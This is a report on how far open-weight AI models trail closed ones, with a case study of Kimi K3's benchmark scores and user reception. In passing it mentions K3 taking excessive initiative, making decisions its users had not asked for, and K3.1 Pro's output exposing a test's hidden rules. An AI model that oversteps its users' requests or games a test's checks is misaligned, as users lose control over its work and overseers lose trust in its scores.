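Developers or volunteers supplied many of the scores on four of the nine public benchmarks, often from tests run under different conditions. No private benchmark has this problem to the same degree. Only three public and three private benchmarks had one independent tester run every model in the same way.

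The public and private benchmarks among those six also differ in subject. The public ones are GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics competition, all of which consist of short questions. The private ones are WeirdML, in which models write unusual machine-learning programs, SimpleBench, which tests reasoning, and METR's long software tasks. Open-weight models had a longer lag in reasoning than in any other category in the study, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private. The models might do worse on them because the tests are private or because they involve reasoning.

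Some private tests may be unfair to open-weight models. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and testers have to send the ARC-AGI puzzles to closed developers' servers. If this access helped closed models pass thresholds early, it lengthened the measured lag. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed group more chances to pass a threshold early by luck.

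In CAISI's software engineering tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six percentage points on the public SWE-bench Verified (75% to 81%) and by 36 points on the private PortBench (42% to 78%). PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI ran both tests itself, so the difference between the two gaps does not come from developers' own figures.

But closed models also rank differently on these two tests. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench, so the tests must require somewhat different skills. Some wide gaps also appear on public tests. GLM-5.2 was 31 points behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges.

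Open-weight models trail by more on private tests than on public ones in the comparisons researchers have made so far. But the private tests also tend to be newer, harder and longer, and researchers cannot tell from current data how much each difference contributes to the gap. A better comparison would use new private tasks and public ones of the same kind and difficulty. MaxxBench's altered coding tasks come close to this, but they may be harder than the originals.

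### Which copy of the model

A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers or an approved partner's. Any company can host an open-weight model, and some do it badly. A host may use faulty software, or store the weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation). Small faults like these are hard to notice and can make answers slightly worse.

This matters most for private tests. To keep their tasks away from model developers, Epoch AI, METR and WeirdML run Chinese open-weight models through other companies that promise not to store the data. If some of these hosts serve weaker copies, private tests will overstate how far the models trail. UK AISI also used outside hosts and made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

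CAISI avoided the problem by downloading the weights and running them on servers it rented. It used a quantised version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve the same one to its customers. It checked the installation by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. The gap on PortBench remained, so bad hosting cannot fully explain the difference between public and private tests. But the checks used short questions and might have missed a fault that appears only in long sessions.

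Small differences in how a model is used can also affect its results. CAISI had to add Z.ai's recommended instructions to the mathematics questions, and without them GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower. A practitioner who finds an open-weight model disappointing may be using a poor copy or leaving out such instructions, and users may disagree about a model for the same reasons.

### Why open-weight models trail

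Researchers and commentators offer four main explanations, and each fits a different part of the evidence.

The first explanation is training towards tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. He says a few American companies pay enormous sums for new training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and Chinese companies buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks Chinese developers can keep up on any test for which a similar environment can be built. This would explain why open-weight models do well on established coding tests and much worse on new ones. He also warns that it would be "incredibly naive" to attribute their success to benchmarks alone.

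Another explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It mainly helps explain why open-weight models are only months behind, since a developer can copy some of a rival's abilities without repeating all of its research. The distilled model may be weaker, though, on requests unlike those used to train it. Cloutier and colleagues think distillation speeds up the spread of new methods. Lambert considers it overrated because current training depends so much on environments in which a model practises for itself. None of the lag estimates separates distilled models from others, so they cannot settle this disagreement.

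Closed developers may also have more varied data, because they have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their products. Lambert expects open-weight developers to struggle most in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where useful data is less public than code is. Open-weight models would then trail by longer in these fields than in programming, but he concedes that there is very little evidence so far.

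The last explanation for the lag is computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and that OpenAI used about 11 times as many for GPT-5. This explanation fits the period in 2024 when the lag vanished, since by Epoch's estimates the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took more computation to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took perhaps 86 times as much computation to train. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Even so, better methods can make up for a great deal of computation within a few months.

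Limits on computing power may matter more in future. In late November, EconoTimes reported that American restrictions could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, from November into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Such delays would increase the backward lag even if the Chinese companies' methods kept improving.

The four explanations can combine. A company with less computing power has good reason to focus its training on the abilities that customers and commentators check first.

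### Closed models that nobody can test

Most estimates cover only models that the public can use, so they understate how far open-weight models trail the models that closed developers have built. Companies often finish a model long before they release it, and they keep some models private for safety or commercial reasons. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it. They estimate that up to 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5.

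Only released models matter to a customer choosing one, but unreleased models also matter to a government that wants to know when open-weight developers will match the most dangerous system in existence. Adding the closed companies' release delay to the lag would overstate it, because open-weight developers also spend time on a finished model before releasing it.

Missing test scores can instead make the lag look longer than it is, as they did in October 2025. Epoch noted then that it had too few scores to rate several new open-weight models that were probably better than DeepSeek's R1.

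### Whether the lag is shrinking

Forecasts from past trends have not done well. In *Prediction*, a June 2026 post for the AI company Doubleword, Dborin (2026) calculated the lag on the Artificial Analysis index over time. It had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, and much of the improvement had come from coding.

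*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the newest estimate. On the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's continuous scale, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind. Ergo matched the level of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched exactly 177 days before the post, so Raschka appears to count up to the day of writing. If so, Kimi's lag includes the weeks since its own release.

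Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open-weight models took to catch up had halved with each generation. For the current generation, which works as agents, they measured from Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. But GPT-5.2 had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With only three generations to compare, whether the lag has halved depends largely on the choice of starting model.

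By contrast, the study of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. UK AISI, however, found that the lag in hacking shrank. Both results could hold if open-weight developers have caught up in coding and hacking, where a program can check success, but fallen further behind elsewhere. Dborin's 18 benchmarks offer some support for this, though differences in method make it hard to be sure.

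### Lags in reliability and taste

Nearly all of these estimates measure capability, meaning how often a model solves tasks with checkable answers, though some of the underlying tests also provide evidence about reliability. For the version of Kimi K2 released in November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Those figures were about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, a model more than eight months older. Epoch estimated an average lag of three to four months for roughly the same period.

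Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at every task and found that the lag depended on how success was measured. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4, a model about four months older. But it solved only 13% of them on every attempt, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4.

UK AISI's simulated networks may show the same weakness, since a single mistake can hold up a long attack. In *Import AI 465*, Clark links GLM-5.2's longer lag there to "big model smell" and thinks open-weight models generalise less well. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, and UK AISI itself treats this result with caution. Lambert also had to restart long sessions more often with open-weight models than with Claude or Codex, but he did not find the open-weight models fundamentally different. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their daily work,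 although Kimi K3 had scored higher on their tests.

There is less evidence about taste. The best open-weight model trails by 18 points on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures part of what maintainers want. That score mixes taste with correctness, and nobody has converted the gap into months.

TasteVal, the test of how efficiently models choose experiments, does allow a rough conversion. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.30 times the efficiency of the best human expert and GLM 5.3 reached 0.59, so they are just under two doublings apart:

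lag = 3 months × log₂(2.30 / 0.59) = about 6 months

The same calculation gives about seven months for Kimi K3. On this measure, open-weight models trail by about as much in research taste as in hacking, and by less than on the private tests in the study of 17 benchmarks. But TasteVal has only eight tasks, and the uncertainty ranges for GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5 overlap, so the true lag could be close to zero or more than ten months.

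## Kimi K3 as a test of rankings against use

Kimi K3 is a good test of public rankings because many people scored, tried and argued about it within a few weeks of July 2026. The rankings placed it close to the best closed models. Many experienced users liked it but thought it was several months behind, and later results can be used to check both views.

### The launch scores

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Three prominent rankings compared it with the two leading closed models:

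| Ranking | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | K3's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | 60 | 59 | 3rd |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1543 | 1574 | 1501 | 2nd |
| Arena, front-end code (rating) | 1679 | 1631 | 1618 | 1st |

Artificial Analysis (2026) called K3's intelligence comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But K3 led Opus 4.8 by 196 points on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of office projects, which implies that K3 would win about 76% of contests between them. The gaps at the top, between Fable 5 and K3, were small. Fable 5's lead on AA-Briefcase implies a win rate of about 54%, and K3's lead on Arena's front-end board, which Counterpoint Research (2026) reported, implies about 57%.

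Moonshot's announcement of K3 covered 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Its pseudonymous author also noted that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, while none tested long documents, hacking, biology or serious mathematics. The list is therefore better evidence of K3's ability at programming and office tasks than of its general ability.

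Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* went further and declared that America's commanding lead was "gone", though its next sentence claimed only that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". It cited two rankings, Arena's front-end board and its general text board, where K3 was ahead of Opus 4.8. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned that early benchmarks and demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 performed in real work. Dubach noted that Moonshot's own launch post conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall and offered a weaker user experience.

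### What early users thought

Few people had much chance to try K3 in its first days. Moonshot's servers were so overloaded that the company paused new subscriptions, and some testers needed several attempts to get a single answer. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of early reactions and said he was less certain than usual because access was poor.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and his best guess was six. He expected it to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser then working at OpenAI, had used K3 only a little, but found it about as good at programming as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That implies a lag of three and a half to six and a half months. Mollick, the Wharton professor who gives models job interviews, called K3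 very good but roughly what he would have expected from a new Chinese model. He thought people were drawing quick conclusions from fairly saturated benchmarks without trying the model on very hard problems.

Other users agreed with the rankings. Eleanor Berger thought K3 was the first open-weight model that belonged where the benchmarks placed it, and said it "actually has good taste". After limited testing, the developer Theo found it far better than Fable 5 and Sol at building 3D scenes in a browser. An OpenAI employee preferred K3 for front-end work, but chose Fable 5 for philosophy and Sol for structured tasks.

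The complaints mostly concerned harder work. Echo Nolan gave three models a difficult problem in machine-learning design. K3's solution was complicated and did not work, one from a version of GPT-5.6 was complicated but workable, and Fable 5's was simple and workable. Petr Baudis gave K3 two tasks he had previously given Fable 5 and found serious deficiencies in K3's work, although he thought a review by Sol would make up the difference. Daniel Mulec said that K3 consistently delivered only 70–90% of what he wanted. These reports are brief, and none of the users judged the models blind.

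Several of the commentators had an interest in the outcome. Ball worked for one of Moonshot's competitors, but so did some of K3's greatest admirers. His colleague, who posts as roon, wrote that K3 was at least on par with the leading public models, then predicted that people would find it somewhat less useful than its scores suggested. Mowshowitz worries about the release of powerful open-weight models. He also complained that people use launches like this one to argue against regulating AI, so he had a reason to resist the claim that China had caught up. Moonshot had reportedly told investors that it planned to list on the stock market within six months.

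### Assessments after the launch

The first check on these impressions was an unofficial score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which Scaling01 calculated from early results by Epoch and Moonshot. K3 scored 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, compared with 160 for Fable 5. This placed K3 between two OpenAI models from earlier in the year and implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The same method gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 was especially weak on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

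Before those results arrived, scaling01 had used K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index to predict an Epoch score of 158.3, which was almost three points too high. That fits the view that the Artificial Analysis index overrated K3, but the prediction's 80% interval ran from 154.5 to 162.0, so the difference could easily be noise. K3's Epoch score also supports Mollick's description of it as a good model that arrived on schedule, since open-weight models were already about four months behind on Epoch AI's index.

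The British and American governments' testing institutes published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability a week after its launch. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 performed well below the leading American models at both exploiting software flaws and attacking a simulated company network, but better than GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models succeeded in six or seven.

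The institutes called these results preliminary and ran only a few tests. They stopped each network attempt after 100 million tokens, which may have lowered the results of a model that works at great length. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models could do more in the tests than they would for an ordinary customer.

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, as it had promised. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that they totalled 1.56 terabytes and that seven providers were already offering the model through one routing service. The licence requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million in any 12 months.

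Artificial Analysis kept changing its index in the following months, and K3's score changed with it:

| Index version | Kimi K3 (max) | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, July | 57 | 60 | not yet released |
| 4.1.1, August | 60 | 62 | 63 |
| 4.3.2, autumn | 44 | – | 51 |
| 5.0.1, from November | no score | – | – |

The August figures come from the firm's post in Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*, and the autumn figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*. K3's gap to Opus 5 grew from three points to seven, although neither model had a new release. K3 still scored well above some closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs Claude Sonnet 5* gives it 44 points on version 4.3, compared with 38 for Sonnet 5.

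On version 5, Artificial Analysis gives K3 a score of 17 at low effort and no score at maximum effort. Moonshot's score of 46 in October was for K3.1 Pro, which the firm now recommends instead of K3. It has published K3's results on the individual tests, but some are for maximum effort and others for low, so their sum would not be meaningful.

Careful comparisons by users are scarce from August onwards. Dubach updated his article in mid-August, but he ran his trial in July. The repeated trials by Li and colleagues fill part of the gap. K3 solved nearly all of their office tasks at least once but few of them every time, which would explain how one user could see it do a job well and another find it unreliable.

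### Maximum effort

K3 could run only at maximum effort at launch, as Willison (2026) observed in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*. His request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle cost 25 cents, because the model used 13,241 tokens for reasoning and 3,417 for the answer. Mowshowitz warned that Moonshot had run all its benchmarks at maximum effort, which could make K3 look better than it would in ordinary use, but the people who found K3 disappointing in July were using the same setting. Artificial Analysis also ran Sol and Opus 4.8 at their maximum settings on AA-Briefcase, so a difference in effort cannot explain K3's lead over them there.

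Effort helps explain the complaints about speed and price. K3 cost $0.94 per task on the July index, about a third as much as Fable 5. But on AA-Briefcase, which has longer tasks, it cost an average of $10.57 per task and took 56 minutes, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. Someone who tried it on long projects would have had good reason to doubt it was a bargain.

Cost also changes the comparison with Opus 5, because the two models score almost the same at a similar cost per task. On version 4.3.2 of the index, K3 at maximum effort scored 44 at $2.00 per task, while Opus 5 at medium effort scored 45 at $2.19. After the July launch, Moonshot added a low setting to K3, which Artificial Analysis lists at 34 on the same version, apparently as an estimate. That is ten points lower than at maximum effort, so people who choose the low setting probably get a much weaker model than the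 one in the July rankings.

### Training towards the tests

Moonshot may have trained K3 on the kinds of task that popular benchmarks contain. Mowshowitz thinks that developers rarely train on test answers as openly as they once did, but that they can still concentrate on short, checkable tasks and neglect abilities that nobody scores. The difference between K3's lags on the two indices fits this account. So does the gap between K3 and Opus 5, which grew as Artificial Analysis made its tests harder and raised the weight of private tests from 20% in July to 45% in version 4.3.

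Artificial Analysis lists K3 at 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which replaced version 2.1 in the index after K3's release. Much of that fall must come from harder tasks, but measuring how much would require the same comparison for a closed model of K3's age. Three months later, K3.1 Pro scored 67% on version 4.0. Better general ability could explain the gain, but K3.1 Pro's output also revealed far more of the test's hidden rules than K3's did.

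K3's results on AA-Briefcase are evidence against the simple explanation that its benchmark scores are inflated. The tasks are private, so K3 could not have learnt the answers from the web. It passed 51% of the rubric criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for Sol, and its analytical quality was rated level with Fable 5's. K3 also came first in July on AutomationBench-AA, with 53%. Artificial Analysis uses withheld tasks for that test too, according to a post archived by The Code.

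Moonshot could have trained K3 on similar office tasks without using any from these tests. But that training should also help with a customer's spreadsheets and workflows, as long as they resemble the training tasks. K3's results suggest that Moonshot chose carefully what to teach it, and show little sign of memorised answers. Attempts to be more exact are guesswork. Gavin Leech, for example, guessed that 25% of K3's unusual benchmark gains came from training for benchmarks, 20% from cheating and 15% from copying from Claude.

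### Uneven strengths

The evidence best supports the explanation that K3 was much better at some kinds of work than at others. It led on front-end code and office workflows, came close to Fable 5 on office projects, and was far behind on advanced mathematics and hacking. Users described a similar pattern. Jake Halloran thought K3 was near the frontier in programming, especially design, and much further behind in writing and knowledge of obscure data.

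K3's strengths varied even within AA-Briefcase. Its analysis was excellent, but its presentation rating was 1471, below Opus 4.8's 1492 and far below Sol's 1660. K3's web pages had won blind votes on Arena, yet it was mediocre at making business documents look professional. A buyer could not judge K3's taste in design from either result alone.

K3's factual knowledge improved, though its higher hallucination rate obscures this. On AA-Omniscience, its accuracy was 46%, up from 33% for its predecessor K2.6, while its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. That rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. K3 therefore gave about 28 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 26 for K2.6.

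Some of the unevenness may come from how Moonshot trained K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 learnt largely from Claude's answers, which would contain little about hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. The joint assessment is consistent with this explanation, but it would also be consistent with Moonshot choosing to leave hacking out of the training data.

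All-or-nothing grading can make a small lead look large. K3 led a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, by a wide margin in the share of tasks on which it met every criterion, but by only 94.6% to 93.6% in the share of individual criteria met. Mowshowitz reported both measures and wanted someone to check the result.

### What reviewers expected

Mowshowitz had watched excitement over about ten earlier Chinese models fade, and expected K3 to fall short of its benchmarks too. He also cites the unofficial Epoch score as evidence of a six-month gap, so his estimate is not independent of that score. Ball's judgement is better evidence because it rested on his own programming sessions, although his limited use and his employer are reasons for caution.

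Expectations could also work in K3's favour, since people were excited about a model of this size that they would soon be able to download. Some disappointment was about price rather than quality. One user admitted expecting K3 to cost about as much as earlier Kimi models.

Arena's voters, the only users in this record who judged K3 without knowing its name, ranked it first for front-end code, which is a reason to trust the enthusiasm about its web pages. Expectations cannot explain the whole gap, because K3 also trailed on mathematics and hacking tests, which do not depend on a reviewer's opinion. Nobody has published a blind comparison of K3 on long programming projects, so it is unclear how much expectations influenced users' judgements of that work.

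### Who was nearer the truth

Mowshowitz, Ball and Mollick were closer to the truth about K3's general ability than those who claimed that America's lead was gone. The unofficial Epoch score puts K3 about five months behind, within the range that Mowshowitz and Ball gave. That claim was also soon out of date. By 6 August, three weeks after K3's launch, Anthropic had released Opus 5, which ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index with 63 points.

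The rankings were more accurate for building web pages and automating routine office software. They were also largely right about analysing documents in a long office project, if someone could wait an hour for the result and improve its appearance. A user who dismissed K3's scores as the result of training for the tests would have missed a strong model for this work.

The sceptical users have the better case on difficult design decisions in code, though it rests mainly on individual reports such as Nolan's and Dubach's. Dubach complained that K3 made decisions he had not asked for, and Moonshot itself listed excessive initiative among the model's limitations. The sceptics' case is stronger for work that K3 must complete correctly every time without supervision, because Li and colleagues measured that directly.

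There is too little evidence to judge K3's prose and conversation. One user saw little reason to choose K3 for coding but called it "an absolute *delight* to talk to", while Halloran counted writing among its weaknesses.
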